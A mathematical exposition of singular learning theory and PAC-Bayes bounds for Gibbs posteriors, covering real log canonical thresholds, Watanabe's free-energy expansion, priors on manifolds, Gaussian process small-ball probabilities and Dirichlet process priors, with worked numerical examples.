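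A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible, and singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the log loss curves at the truth. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, list mixtures, factor analysis, hidden Markov models and neural networks as singular. Their running example is a network with one hidden unit, which predicts a·tanh(bx). If the true function is zero, a change of variables turns the network's excess risk into (ab)².

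### The real log canonical threshold

Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory on a general version of this calculation. Write Δ(θ) for the excess risk. Suppose Δ is analytic, meaning that it has a power series around every point, on a compact Θ, and that the prior density is smooth and positive. Then, as r tends to zero,

π(B_r) ≈ C·r^κ·(log(1/r))^(m−1)

for some C > 0. The exponent κ is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The usual symbol for the RLCT is λ, which here already stands for the learning rate. Regular models have κ = d/2 and m = 1, and the (ab)² example has κ = 1/2 and m = 2. With a positive prior density, κ is never more than d/2.

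An equivalent definition uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = E_π[Δ(θ)^z].

The function ζ(z) is finite when z has positive real part and extends to the rest of the complex plane apart from isolated poles. The pole nearest zero lies at −κ and has order m. The poles are linked to volume because ζ(z) is the integral of r^z against the distribution of Δ under the prior. A term r^κ in π(B_r) contributes κ/(z+κ), which has a simple pole at −κ, and an extra factor log(1/r) makes the pole double. In the example, the average of |a|^(2z) is 1/(2z+1) and ζ(z) is its square, so ζ(z) has a double pole at −1/2.

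For harder models, we look for coordinates in which the risk is a single product. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such coordinates exist, though they may differ between patches of Θ. In each patch, Δ becomes a positive factor times u_1^(2k_1)⋯u_d^(2k_d), and the prior density, including the Jacobian of the change of variables, becomes a positive factor times u_1^(h_1)⋯u_d^(h_d). Then κ is the smallest value of (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain this minimum.

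Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this rule with a short probabilistic argument. If u_j has density proportional to u_j^(h_j) on [0,1], then −log(u_j^(2k_j)) has an exponential distribution with rate (h_j+1)/(2k_j). The negative log of the product is a sum of independent exponential variables, and the smallest rate determines how fast its tail decays. When m of them share that rate, their sum has a gamma distribution with shape m, whose tail gives the power of the logarithm.

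The Jacobian matters when several parameters must vanish together. For example, in the patch x = u, y = uv, the function Δ = (x² + y²)z² becomes u²z²(1 + v²), with a Jacobian factor u. The candidate exponents are (1+1)/2 = 1 from u and 1/2 from z. The smaller is κ = 1/2, with m = 1, whereas d/2 = 3/2.

### Watanabe's expansion

Under the log loss with λ = n, which is Bayes' rule, suppose the model is well-specified. Watanabe's expansion of the partition function is

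−log Z_n = nR_n(θ*) + κ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, summarise the conditions. The parameter space is compact and the log-likelihood ratios have power series in the parameters. A square-integrable function of the data also bounds those ratios.

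The terms after κ log n can matter a lot, as the (ab)² example shows. At n = 10,000, the deterministic counterpart of the penalty, −log E_π[exp(−nΔ)], is 3.0 for (ab)² and 9.5 for a² + b². For (ab)², κ log n alone is 4.6.

The expansion also gives a rate for the averaged predictor. Z_{n+1}/Z_n is the density that the Bayesian predictive distribution assigns to the next data point, so the predictor's average log loss is the expected increase in −log Z_n. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, use this identity to obtain an expected excess risk of κ/n, up to smaller terms. The rate has no log n factor because κ log(n+1) − κ log n is about κ/n.

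In singular models, κ depends on the unknown true distribution. Drton and Plummer fitted a mixture of two unit-variance normals with an unknown weight and two unknown means. If the data come from two different normals, κ is 3/2, half the parameter count. If they come from one normal, κ is 3/4. They simulated 200 datasets at each of several sample sizes between 50 and 100 and plotted the average log partition function against log n. The fitted slopes correspond to exponents of 1.49 and 0.81, so the theory was a good approximation even at these small sample sizes.

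Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the exponent to data compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Their code first transmits a hypothesis, to a precision of order 1/n in excess risk, and then the data encoded with that hypothesis. Its total length exceeds the ideal by κ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term. The divergence of the restricted prior grows in the same way when r is of order 1/n.

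### Finite-sample bounds

Watanabe's remainder is bounded only in probability as n grows with the model fixed. Chenyang Wang and Yun Yang aim for a statement at every n in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*. Their assumption resembles the Bernstein condition but covers unbounded losses. For constants L and b and every t with |t| ≤ 1/(2b),

E[exp(t(ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ*, x) − Δ(θ)))] ≤ exp(t²LΔ(θ)/2).

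For regression with squared loss, predictions bounded by B and sub-Gaussian noise with variance parameter σ², they prove this with L = 32B² + 4σ². They also verify it near the optimum for logistic loss, when the label probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

Let η = λ/n be smaller than both 2/L and 1/(2b). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_{ρ_λ}[R] − R(θ*) ≤ [2/((1 − ηL/2)λ)] · { −log E_π[exp(−(1 + ηL/2)λΔ(θ)/2)] + log(2/δ) }.

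The assumption limits deviations in both directions, and the proof needs both. One direction bounds the risk of the Gibbs posterior by its training loss plus the divergence term. The posterior minimises that sum, so any other distribution can replace it on the right. The opposite direction bounds the training loss of the replacement by its true risk. Wang and Yang then choose a Gibbs prior as the replacement, and the risk and divergence combine into the integral. Expanding the integral gives

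κ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C_0

inside the braces, where C_0 does not depend on n. The bound covers the randomised predictor and, for a convex loss, the averaged one. For bounded losses, the fast-rate theorem already gives the rate κ log(n)/n once κ replaces d_π.

In the (ab)² example, B = σ = 1 gives L = 36. With η = 1/36, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the excess risk is 0.0010. Replacing (ab)² with a² + b² in the integral gives a bound of 0.0020.

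Their main application is matrix completion. The task is to recover a d_1 × d_2 matrix M* of rank s from n noisy observations of randomly chosen entries. The model writes the matrix as UV, where U has H columns, V has H rows and H exceeds s. The excess risk is the mean squared error over all entries. The proof gives

κ = ½ · min over t = 0, …, H−s of { s(d_1+d_2−s) + t(d_1−s) + (H−s−t)(d_2−s−t) }.

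The first term in braces is the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank s. The other two count the conditions that make the surplus parts of U and V multiply to zero when the surplus part of V has rank t. If two values of t tie for the minimum, m is 2. The closed formula printed in the theorem has a sign error in that case. With d_1 = d_2 = H = 2 and s = 1, it gives 1.75, but taking the minimum directly gives 2. The minimum also agrees with Drton and Plummer's values for reduced-rank regression, which has the same excess risk up to scale. For five responses, three covariates and a fitted rank of 3, they list 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 for true ranks 0 to 3.

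If 1,000 users rate 20 items, the true rank is 1 and H is 10, then κ is 595. Wang and Yang compare their exponent with half the number of parameters in U and V, which is 5,100 here, and with half the number of matrix entries, which is 10,000. They run no experiments.

For ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of their input and zero, Wang and Yang use a bound from Nagayasu and Watanabe. If a smaller network generated the data, κ is at most half that network's parameter count, however large the fitted network is. For example, a true network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output has 61 parameters. A fitted network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about a million, but κ is still at most 30.5. Nagayasu and Watanabe prove this bound only for bounded or nonnegative inputs, a restriction that Wang and Yang's theorem omits. For general inputs, the bound has an extra term that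 grows with the width of the first hidden layer, which raises it to 528 in this example.

### Constants, computation and training

An exponent determines the bound only when n is large enough for κ log n to outweigh the constant. In the matrix example, Wang and Yang's explicit constant includes the term

9(H−s+2)²(d_1+d_2−s)·log(2s·d_1·d_2),

which is about 11.8 million, while κ log n is about 8,200 at a million observations. With entries and noise of order 1, the bound stays above 4, the largest possible squared error, until n passes 420 million. The constant comes from a series of crude estimates of the integral, so the true remainder may be far smaller.

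The ReLU result has a similar gap. Nagayasu and Watanabe find a region of good parameters by making the incoming weights of surplus units negative, which switches those units off. In the million-parameter example, this imposes about 995,000 sign conditions. Under a symmetric prior, each condition halves the region's mass, so together they add roughly 690,000 to the constant, while the 30.5·log n term is 421 at a million examples. The available guarantee therefore grows with the size of the fitted network, even though the exponent does not.

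The remainder can also diverge as the truth approaches a singularity. Let the model predict ab·x + ab²·z, where x and z are independent random signs, with the same uniform prior. If the true function is zero, κ is 1/2. If the truth is a = 1/2 and b = b_0 ≠ 0, only one parameter value is optimal, and κ is 1. For very small r, π(B_r) is then about 1.57·r/b_0². At b_0 = 0.01 the factor is 15,700, so (d/2) log n overstates the penalty by 9.7, and the discrepancy grows without limit as b_0 tends to zero. This approximation holds only for r well below b_0⁴ = 10⁻⁸. With fewer than about 10⁸ examples, this truth is hard to distinguish from zero, and the exponent 1 is a poor guide to the actual penalty. Because κ jumps, Drton and Plummer reject estimating the truth and looking up its κ, and their criterion instead averages over the possible submodels.

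Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, notes that exact values of κ are known only for particular singular models and that no general method has been found. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) studies another family, the models used to score tests.

κ can also be estimated numerically. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) includes a method that does not require knowing the true distribution. It is based on the fact that λ times the average excess risk under a Gibbs distribution tends to κ. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports an estimate of 6.329 for a reduced-rank regression whose exact value is 6. Convergence can be slow when m exceeds 1. In the (ab)² example, with the Gibbs prior π_β, the product has a limit of 0.5 but is 0.41 at β = 10,000 and only 0.44 at β = 1,000,000.

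For large neural networks, researchers estimate a local learning coefficient, which is the same exponent computed from the volume around one trained set of weights. Urdshals and colleagues did this for the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over much of training, the estimates rose linearly with the number of bits needed to store the weights without losing accuracy. Nobody knows the true coefficients of such models, so this linear relationship is an indirect check on the estimates.

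These results do not give a guarantee for a network trained by gradient descent. The theorems concern a distribution that weights every parameter by its prior and its fit to the data, whereas training follows one path to a single point, and a point mass has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to stochastic gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to prefer singular solutions, even though the posterior concentrates on the most singular ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models but describes the link to training larger ones as conjectural.

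### Spheres and orthonormal frames

When the hypotheses form a smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension d inside a D-dimensional space, the exponent is d/2 if the prior is spread over the surface itself. Take D = 3, let the data be unit vectors x, and look for the unit vector θ that minimises the average of ||x−θ||²/4. If the mean of x has length g > 0, the best θ* points in the direction of the mean, and a vector at angle φ from θ* has excess risk g(1 − cos φ)/2. B_r is therefore a cap of height 2r/g. Archimedes showed that a cap's area is proportional to its height, so under the uniform distribution on the sphere

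π(B_r) = r/g, for r ≤ g.

The condition holds with d_π = 1, half the sphere's dimension of 2, rather than 3/2. With g = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the slow-rate inequality at λ ≈ 680 bounds the average excess risk of the randomised predictor by 0.019. A direction drawn from the prior has an average excess risk of 0.25.

A uniform prior on the solid ball fails here because the sphere has no volume, so any prior with a density on the surrounding space gives it probability zero. Then π(B_r) = 0 for every r, and every posterior on the sphere has infinite divergence from the prior. Allowing θ to leave the sphere avoids this but changes the optimal θ to the mean of x, which lies strictly inside the ball unless all the data points coincide.

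The model can also keep three free coordinates. If the loss depends only on the direction θ/||θ||, the length of θ is redundant and the model is singular. Under the uniform prior on the ball, the direction is uniform on the sphere, so π(B_r) is again r/g and the RLCT is 1.

Tang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Inference on Riemannian Submanifold*, give conditions for general surfaces. The surface must be smooth near θ*, and the prior must have a positive and Lipschitz density there with respect to the surface's own volume. The risk must have a smooth extension and rise quadratically away from θ*. A small piece of the surface is then nearly flat, so the ball argument works in its d tangent directions. With λ = n and further conditions on the loss, they prove that the Gibbs posterior, projected onto the tangent space, is approximately normal with variances of order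 1/n. As in the cube example, this spread adds about d/(2n) to the randomised predictor's risk. When the model is also well-specified in the surrounding space, they show that intervals for a smooth function of θ are never longer, in large samples, than those from a prior on all D coordinates.

Matrices of exactly rank s also form a manifold, with dimension s(d_1+d_2−s). If the rank in the matrix example were known to be 1, a prior on the rank-1 manifold would give an exponent of 509.5 instead of 595. The nine surplus columns account for the difference.

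Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in data, uses sets of k orthonormal vectors in D dimensions. If we choose the vectors one at a time, the first has D−1 free directions, the second has D−2, and so on, for a total of Dk − k(k+1)/2. For D = 10 and k = 2 the total is 17, so the exponent is 8.5, whereas counting all 20 coordinates would give 10. If the loss depends only on the plane that the two vectors span, rotating them within the plane doesn't change the loss, which removes one more dimension and lowers the exponent to 8.

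Winter, Melikechi and Dunson (2023), in *Sequential Gibbs Posteriors with Applications to Principal Component Analysis*, also define the prior density with respect to the manifold's own volume. They find that one learning rate can't give every parameter an accurate interval, even in the simpler problem of estimating a mean and a variance together. When they tuned λ so that 95% intervals for the variance were accurate, the intervals for the mean contained the true mean between 0% and 60% of the time, depending on the data distribution. With a separate learning rate for each parameter, coverage was 95% in all four distributions they tried.

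## Function spaces, where prior mass is exponentially small

In a singular model, the exponent in the prior-mass condition can be far below half the parameter count, but it is still finite. When each hypothesis is a whole function, the usual priors have no finite exponent. Gibbs posteriors can still learn in such models, but more slowly, at a rate that depends on how fast π(B_r) shrinks.

In regression with squared loss, a hypothesis f predicts y by f(x), and the best prediction f*(x) is the average of y at input x. If x is uniform on [0,1], the excess risk of f is ∫(f(x) − f*(x))² dx, which is the squared L² distance ‖f − f*‖². So B_r is an L² ball of radius √r around f*, and π(B_r) is a small-ball probability.

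### No uniform volume, and no power of r

Function spaces have no counterpart to the uniform prior used in the cube example. Let e_1, e_2, … be mutually orthogonal functions of length 1, such as √2·sin(πkx). For each k, the ball of radius s/4 centred at (s/2)e_k lies inside the ball of radius s around zero. These small balls are disjoint because their centres are about 0.71s apart. There are infinitely many of them, so if they all had the same positive volume, the larger ball would have infinite volume. Any prior must therefore give almost no mass to most of the small balls.

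The usual priors on functions are Gaussian. They draw a random function

W = Σ √μ_k · ξ_k · e_k,

where the ξ_k are independent standard normal variables and the positive numbers μ_k have a finite sum. The squared length of W is Σ μ_k ξ_k². If f* = 0, then W can lie in B_r only if the first k terms of this sum are together at most r. That event concerns a Gaussian vector in k dimensions, and its probability is at most a constant times r^(k/2). This holds for every k, so π(B_r) falls faster than any power of r.

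### Brownian motion as a prior

Brownian motion is a random continuous path that starts at 0 and has independent normal increments over disjoint intervals, each with variance equal to the interval's length. Using it as a prior on regression functions assumes little more than that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Chigansky and Kleptsyna (2024), in *Asymptotic analysis in problems with fractional processes*, give the series for Brownian motion exactly, with μ_k = 1/((k−½)²π²) and e_k = √2·sin((k−½)πx).

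For f* = 0, a classical result of Cameron and Martin gives the small-ball probability. In the notation used here, Nazarov and Petrova (2023), in *$L_2$-small ball asymptotics for Gaussian random functions*, state it as

π(B_r) ≈ 4·√(r/π)·exp(−1/(8r)), as r tends to 0.

A weaker statement that holds for every r has a short proof. It starts from the Cameron–Martin formula, which *Small Ball Probabilities for the Infinite-Dimensional Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process in Sobolev Spaces* (2016) quotes:

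E[exp(−p∫W²)] = (cosh √(2p))^(−1/2), for p > 0.

By Markov's inequality, π(B_r) is at most exp(pr) times this average. Since cosh u ≥ e^u/2, the product is at most √2·exp(pr − √(p/2)). The exponent is smallest at p = 1/(8r²), which gives

π(B_r) ≤ √2·exp(−1/(8r)).

The polynomial condition π(B_r) ≥ (r/c)^d_π would therefore require d_π·log(c/r) ≥ 1/(8r) − 0.35 for all small r. As r → 0, the left side grows like log(1/r) and the right side like 1/r, so no c and d_π satisfy the condition. The last column of the table shows the exponent d_π needed at each r if c = 1.

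| r | π(B_r) | −log π(B_r) | Exponent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 127.6 | 18.5 |
| 0.0001 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ | 1,254 | 136 |

The series shows where 1/r comes from. The terms of Σ μ_k ξ_k² beyond the K-th add up to about 1/(π²K) on average. For the whole sum to be as small as r, roughly the first 1/(π²r) variables (about ten at r = 0.01) must all be unusually close to zero. Each of them contributes a factor below 1, so the logarithm of the probability is proportional to 1/r.

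A different prior, one that gives a tenth of its mass to straight lines with a smooth density on slope and intercept, satisfies the polynomial condition whenever f* is a straight line. But no prior can satisfy it for every target in a rich class. Dividing [0,1] into m equal intervals and putting a tent of height 1/(2m) on each, pointing up or down, gives 2^m functions with slope at most 1. By a standard argument from coding theory, we can choose at least 2^(m/8) of them such that any two differ on at least an eighth of the intervals. These are at least 0.2/m apart, so the balls of radius 0.1/m around them are disjoint. Their masses add up to at most 1, so at least one ball has mass 2^(−m/8) or less. Setting r = 0.01/m² shows that, for every prior and every small r, some target with slope at most 1 has −log π(B_r) of at least about 0.0087/√r.

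### The condition that replaces the polynomial one

The restricted prior still works, however small π(B_r) is. In the slow-rate bound r + log(1/π(B_r))/λ + λ/(8n), the middle term does no harm as long as it is no larger than the first, which means

−log π(B_r) ≤ λr.

So π(B_r) may be exponentially small, as long as it is at least exp(−λr). Unlike the polynomial condition, this one involves a single radius for each λ, and the smallest r that satisfies it determines the rate. Syring and Martin use the same condition for posterior mass, with a constant in front of λr and their smaller set G_r in place of B_r.

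Suppose that −log π(B_r) ≤ C·r^(−a) for small r, with constants C and a > 0. The sum r + C·r^(−a)/λ is smallest at r = (aC/λ)^(1/(1+a)), where it equals (1 + 1/a)·r. This minimum shrinks like λ^(−1/(1+a)) as λ grows.

In the slow-rate inequality, this term has to balance λ/(8n). The best λ is of order n^((1+a)/(2+a)), and the excess risk falls like

n^(−1/(2+a)).

Under the Bernstein condition, λ can be a fixed fraction of n and the term λ/(8n) disappears. The excess risk then falls like

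n^(−1/(1+a)).

Both rates are for the randomised predictor, averaged over samples, and for the squared loss they also cover the averaged predictor.

The value of a depends on how rough the prior's paths are. Integrated Brownian motion is smoother than Brownian motion, and van der Vaart and van Zanten's *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008) reports a = 1/3 for it. Fractional Brownian motion generalizes Brownian motion with a roughness parameter H between 0 and 1, and Chigansky and Kleptsyna's formula gives a = 1/(2H).

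| Prior | a | Slow rate | Rate under the Bernstein condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| d parameters, polynomial condition | 0 | n^(−1/2), up to logarithms | n^(−1), up to logarithms |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 1/3 | n^(−3/7) | n^(−3/4) |
| Brownian motion | 1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| Fractional Brownian motion, H = 1/4 | 2 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/3) |

The parametric row is the limit of the others as a tends to 0. For every a > 0,

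d_π·log(c/r) ≤ (d_π/(ea))·(c/r)^a,

so a prior that satisfies the polynomial condition also satisfies the exponential one with a as small as we like. The price is a constant that grows like 1/a. Choosing a = 1/log(c/r) turns the inequality into an equality, which brings back the factor of log n.

Some priors lie between the two cases. If μ_k = e^(−k), the random functions are extremely smooth, and an asymptotic formula quoted by Nazarov and Petrova gives −log π(B_r) ≈ ¼·log²(1/r). As r shrinks, this exceeds d_π·log(1/r) for any d_π, so the polynomial condition fails. But the rate under the Bernstein condition is still log²(n)/n, only slightly slower than in a parametric model.

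### The Brownian bounds in numbers

Both oracle inequalities require a loss between 0 and 1, but Brownian paths are unbounded. If the outcomes lie in [−½, ½], we can clip each path to that interval. Clipping never moves a prediction farther from f*, so it cannot decrease π(B_r). The Bernstein condition then holds with K = 2. With g = f − f*, the excess loss at x is g² − 2g·(y − f*), and its second moment is at most g⁴ + g² ≤ 2g².

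For f* = 0, the Cameron–Martin formula gives the infimum over all posteriors directly, so we don't need the restricted prior. Before clipping, the infimum is log(cosh √(2λ))/(2λ), which is at most 1/√(2λ), and clipping can only lower it. The slow-rate bound is then 1/√(2λ) + λ/(8n), which is smallest at λ = 2n^(2/3), where it equals 0.75·n^(−1/3). Under the Bernstein condition, λ = n/4 and the bound is 2/√(2λ) ≈ 2.83/√n.

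| n | Slow-rate bound | Bound under the Bernstein condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0028 |

For comparison, a clipped path drawn from the prior has an average excess risk of about 0.145. Learning does take place, but a hundred times as much data reduces the better bound only tenfold.

### Targets other than zero

By Anderson's lemma, a zero-mean Gaussian prior gives a ball of fixed radius the most mass when the ball is centred at the origin, so zero is the easiest target. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) cites this lemma and bounds how much mass the ball loses when its centre moves.

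The bound uses a space H of functions attached to the prior, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For Brownian motion, H contains the functions h with h(0) = 0 and a square-integrable derivative, and the squared norm is ‖h‖_H² = ∫h′(x)² dx. Brownian paths themselves are too rough to belong to H. For h in H and every ε,

P(‖W − h‖ ≤ ε) ≥ exp(−½‖h‖_H²)·P(‖W‖ ≤ ε).

So a target in H adds at most ½‖f*‖_H² to the divergence, whatever the radius. Similarly, with the Gaussian prior in finite dimensions, the distance of θ* from the centre added a fixed amount.

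For f*(x) = ½·sin(2πkx), the added divergence is 2.47k². With one wave (k = 1) and 10,000 examples, this raises the bound under the Bernstein condition only from 0.028 to 0.030. With ten waves, the added divergence is 247 and the bound is 0.23, which is useless because always predicting zero has an excess risk of 0.125. With a million examples, the bound for ten waves is 0.0048.

If f* lies outside H, we first approximate it by some h in H. When ‖h − f*‖ ≤ ε, the ball of radius 2ε around f* contains the ball of radius ε around h. Van der Vaart and van Zanten combine the two costs in the concentration function

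φ(ε) = inf{ ‖h‖_H² : ‖h − f*‖ < ε } − log P(‖W‖ < ε).

The second term is the small-ball cost, which depends only on the prior. The first is the cost of approximating the target by functions in H. Together they give −log π(B_r) ≤ φ(ε) for r = 4ε². In several models, including regression and density estimation, the Bayes posterior concentrates within a constant times ε_n of the truth if

φ(ε_n) ≤ n·ε_n².

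With r = ε_n² and λ proportional to n, this is again the exponential condition.

The theory also requires f* to be a limit of functions in H. For Brownian motion, every square-integrable function is such a limit in L² distance. In the uniform distance, which density estimation requires, the limits must be zero at x = 0, like the paths. Starting the path at an independent normal value removes this restriction.

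### When the prior has the wrong smoothness

A function is β-smooth, for β ≤ 1, if its values at x and x′ differ by at most a constant times |x − x′|^β. For β > 1 the definition also involves derivatives. Brownian paths are β-smooth for every β < ½ but not for β = ½.

To approximate a β-smooth target f* with β < 1 under the Brownian prior, we can average it over a window of width σ. The averaged function differs from f* by at most order σ^β, and its slope is at most of order σ^(β−1), so its squared norm in H is at most of order σ^(2β−2). To come within distance √r of f*, we need σ of order r^(1/(2β)), which makes the bound on the squared norm of order r^(−(1−β)/β).

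The small-ball term is 1/(8r), so a is the larger of 1 and (1−β)/β. For β ≥ ½ the small-ball term dominates, and the excess risk under the Bernstein condition falls at the rate n^(−1/2) however smooth the target is. Van der Vaart and van Zanten call this disappointing but not surprising, because the data can't smooth out the roughness of the prior's paths. For β < ½ the approximation term dominates and the rate is n^(−β).

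Dolera, Favaro and Giordano (2026), in *Posterior contraction rates in Sobolev norms and Bayesian derivative estimation*, prove a general formula for Gaussian series priors. If the prior has smoothness α, the target has smoothness β and the inputs have d dimensions, the squared distance to the truth falls like

n^(−2·min(α, β)/(2α+d)).

For d = 1, the formula gives these rates for the two priors from the earlier table:

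| Prior | Target with β = ½ | Target with β = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian motion (α = ½) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| Integrated Brownian motion (α = 3/2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−3/4) |

When the prior's smoothness matches the target's smoothness β, the rate is n^(−2β/(2β+1)), which is minimax optimal. A prior that is too smooth can slow convergence. With a rough target, integrated Brownian motion needs 16 times as much data to halve the excess risk, while Brownian motion needs four times as much.

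Castillo (2008), in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, proved lower bounds in terms of the same concentration function. These bounds establish the exact rate in various settings, so the slow rates above are not just the result of loose upper bounds.

### Rescaling the prior

One remedy is to change the size of the random functions as n grows. Use cW in place of W, for a number c > 0. The small-ball cost becomes c²/(8r), and the cost of a target in H becomes A/(2c²), where A = ∫f*′(x)² dx. A smaller c makes the ball around zero easier to hit but makes the target harder to reach. The sum is smallest at c² = 2√(Ar), where it equals

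√A/(2√r).

The exponent a drops from 1 to ½, which improves the rate under the Bernstein condition from n^(−1/2) to n^(−2/3), the minimax rate for one derivative. The best c² is of order n^(−1/3), so the prior depends on the sample size but not on the data, which the PAC-Bayes theorems allow.

For the target ½·sin(2πx), where A = 4.93, the bounds under the Bernstein condition are:

| n | Brownian motion, c = 1 | Brownian motion, best c |
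|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.022 (c = 0.52) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0010 (c = 0.24) |

van der Vaart and van Zanten (2007), in *Bayesian inference with rescaled Gaussian process priors*, showed that rescaling can restore optimal rates for the Bayes posterior too.

The best c depends on A, which the analyst doesn't know. A mixture of priors with 20 equally weighted scales avoids the problem and adds only log 20 ≈ 3.0 to the divergence, or 0.0024 to the bound at 10,000 examples.

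Nieman and Szabó (2025), in *Adaptive sparse variational approximations for Gaussian process regression*, analyse such mixtures for ordinary Bayesian regression. For each setting of the prior's tuning parameters, they define a rate ε such that a ball around the truth, with radius a constant times ε, has prior mass exactly exp(−nε²). Under further conditions, the posterior from the mixture contracts at essentially the best of these rates, although the best setting is not known in advance. Exact computation is slow for large samples, so they also study a variational approximation. It keeps the same rate if, for some good setting, its family contains a distribution whose average KL divergence from the exact posterior is small compared with nε². In their examples, the rates are minimax optimal over a range of smoothness levels.

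### What ordinary Bayesian inference needs in addition

The exponential condition comes from Bayesian statistics. Dolera and colleagues trace the study of contraction rates to a 2000 paper by Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart and a 2001 paper by Shen and Wasserman, which refined older results that showed convergence without a rate. A posterior contracts at rate ε_n if the mass it gives to hypotheses farther than a constant times ε_n from the truth tends to zero. The theorem of Ghosal and colleagues requires more than prior mass near the truth:

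- The prior mass near the truth, at radius ε_n, is at least exp(−nε_n²), up to a constant in the exponent.
- Some subset of the hypotheses, called a sieve, can be covered by about exp(nε_n²) balls of radius ε_n. The log of this number is the entropy.
- The prior mass outside the sieve is at most exp(−Cnε_n²), for a large enough C.

In the earlier ratio N/D for the posterior mass of the bad hypotheses, prior mass near the truth keeps D from being too small, and the last two conditions are needed to control N. N is an average of likelihood ratios between bad hypotheses and the truth. If the truth generated the data, each ratio has expected value 1, however bad the hypothesis is. This expected value doesn't guarantee that N is small, so many bad hypotheses could together outweigh the good ones.

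The classical proof uses statistical tests. Each test uses the sample to choose between the truth and a small ball of alternatives. On samples where the test favours the truth, the likelihood ratio of an alternative averages to the probability that the test would wrongly reject that alternative, which is exponentially small. The proof needs one test for each ball, so the number of balls has to be limited. Outside the sieve there are no tests, so the prior must put little mass there to keep N small.

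A fractional posterior, with λ = αn for α < 1, does not need the tests. The average of the likelihood ratio raised to the power α is

exp(−(1−α)·n·D_α(θ)),

where D_α(θ) is the Rényi divergence of order α between the model at θ and the truth. It is positive for every wrong distribution, so bad hypotheses lose weight exponentially fast without any help. For two normal distributions with unit variance and means δ apart, the factor per example at α = ½ is exp(−δ²/8). At α = 1 it is exactly 1.

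Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, used this to prove contraction from a prior-mass condition alone. They also gave a counterexample in which the ordinary posterior fails to contract without some limit on the complexity of the parameter space. Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, turned the argument into a PAC-Bayes bound. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is at most r. If −log π(B(r)) ≤ nr, then

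average over samples of E_ρ[D_α(θ)] ≤ ((1+α)/(1−α))·r,

where ρ is the fractional posterior. The proof uses the restricted prior, and they remark that this choice had been hidden in earlier studies of contraction.

Their bound covers the Brownian prior with normal noise and no clipping. If the noise has variance 1 and f* = 0, the condition is roughly 1/(16r) ≤ nr, so r is about 1/(4√n). With n = 10,000 and α = ½, the average divergence is at most about 0.008. For small distances D_½ is about a quarter of ‖f − f*‖², so the excess risk is at most about 0.03, close to the 0.028 found for the clipped paths.

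Like Grünwald and Mehta's theorem, the bound gives no guarantee for the ordinary posterior, where α = 1. In a misspecified model, Alquier and Ridgway's bound also contains α/(1−α) times the smallest KL divergence between the true distribution and any distribution in the model, and this term does not shrink with more data.

Requiring only the prior-mass condition allows a wider choice of priors. *Bayesian sparse multiple regression for simultaneous rank reduction and variable selection* (2016) quotes Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang's remark that the condition on the mass outside the sieve essentially excludes heavy-tailed priors on hyperparameters. The paper adds that the prior-mass condition can be technically hard to check even when it is the only condition.

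For a fixed Gaussian prior, the extra conditions add no restriction. Van der Vaart and van Zanten prove that whenever φ(ε_n) ≤ nε_n², a suitable sieve exists and all three conditions hold, up to constants. The ordinary Bayes posterior under a Brownian prior therefore contracts at n^(−1/4) in distance for targets with β ≥ ½. This is n^(−1/2) in squared distance, the same rate as the PAC-Bayes bound under the Bernstein condition.

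## Priors over probability measures

In some problems the unknown is the whole distribution of the data rather than a function that predicts one variable from another. A hypothesis is then a probability measure P on a space K, and the best hypothesis is the true distribution, μ. Unless K is finite, no finite list of numbers describes every P, so putting a prior on P raises the same difficulty as putting one on functions. The standard prior is the Dirichlet process. Terje Mildner's *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (November 2026) works out how fast a Gibbs posterior learns under this prior when K is a compact metric space, such as a closed interval or a cube.

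### The Dirichlet process

If K has only N points, a measure on it is a list of weights m_1, …, m_N that add up to 1. The Dirichlet distribution with positive parameters a_1, …, a_N is a distribution over such lists, with density proportional to

m_1^(a_1−1) · m_2^(a_2−1) ⋯ m_N^(a_N−1).

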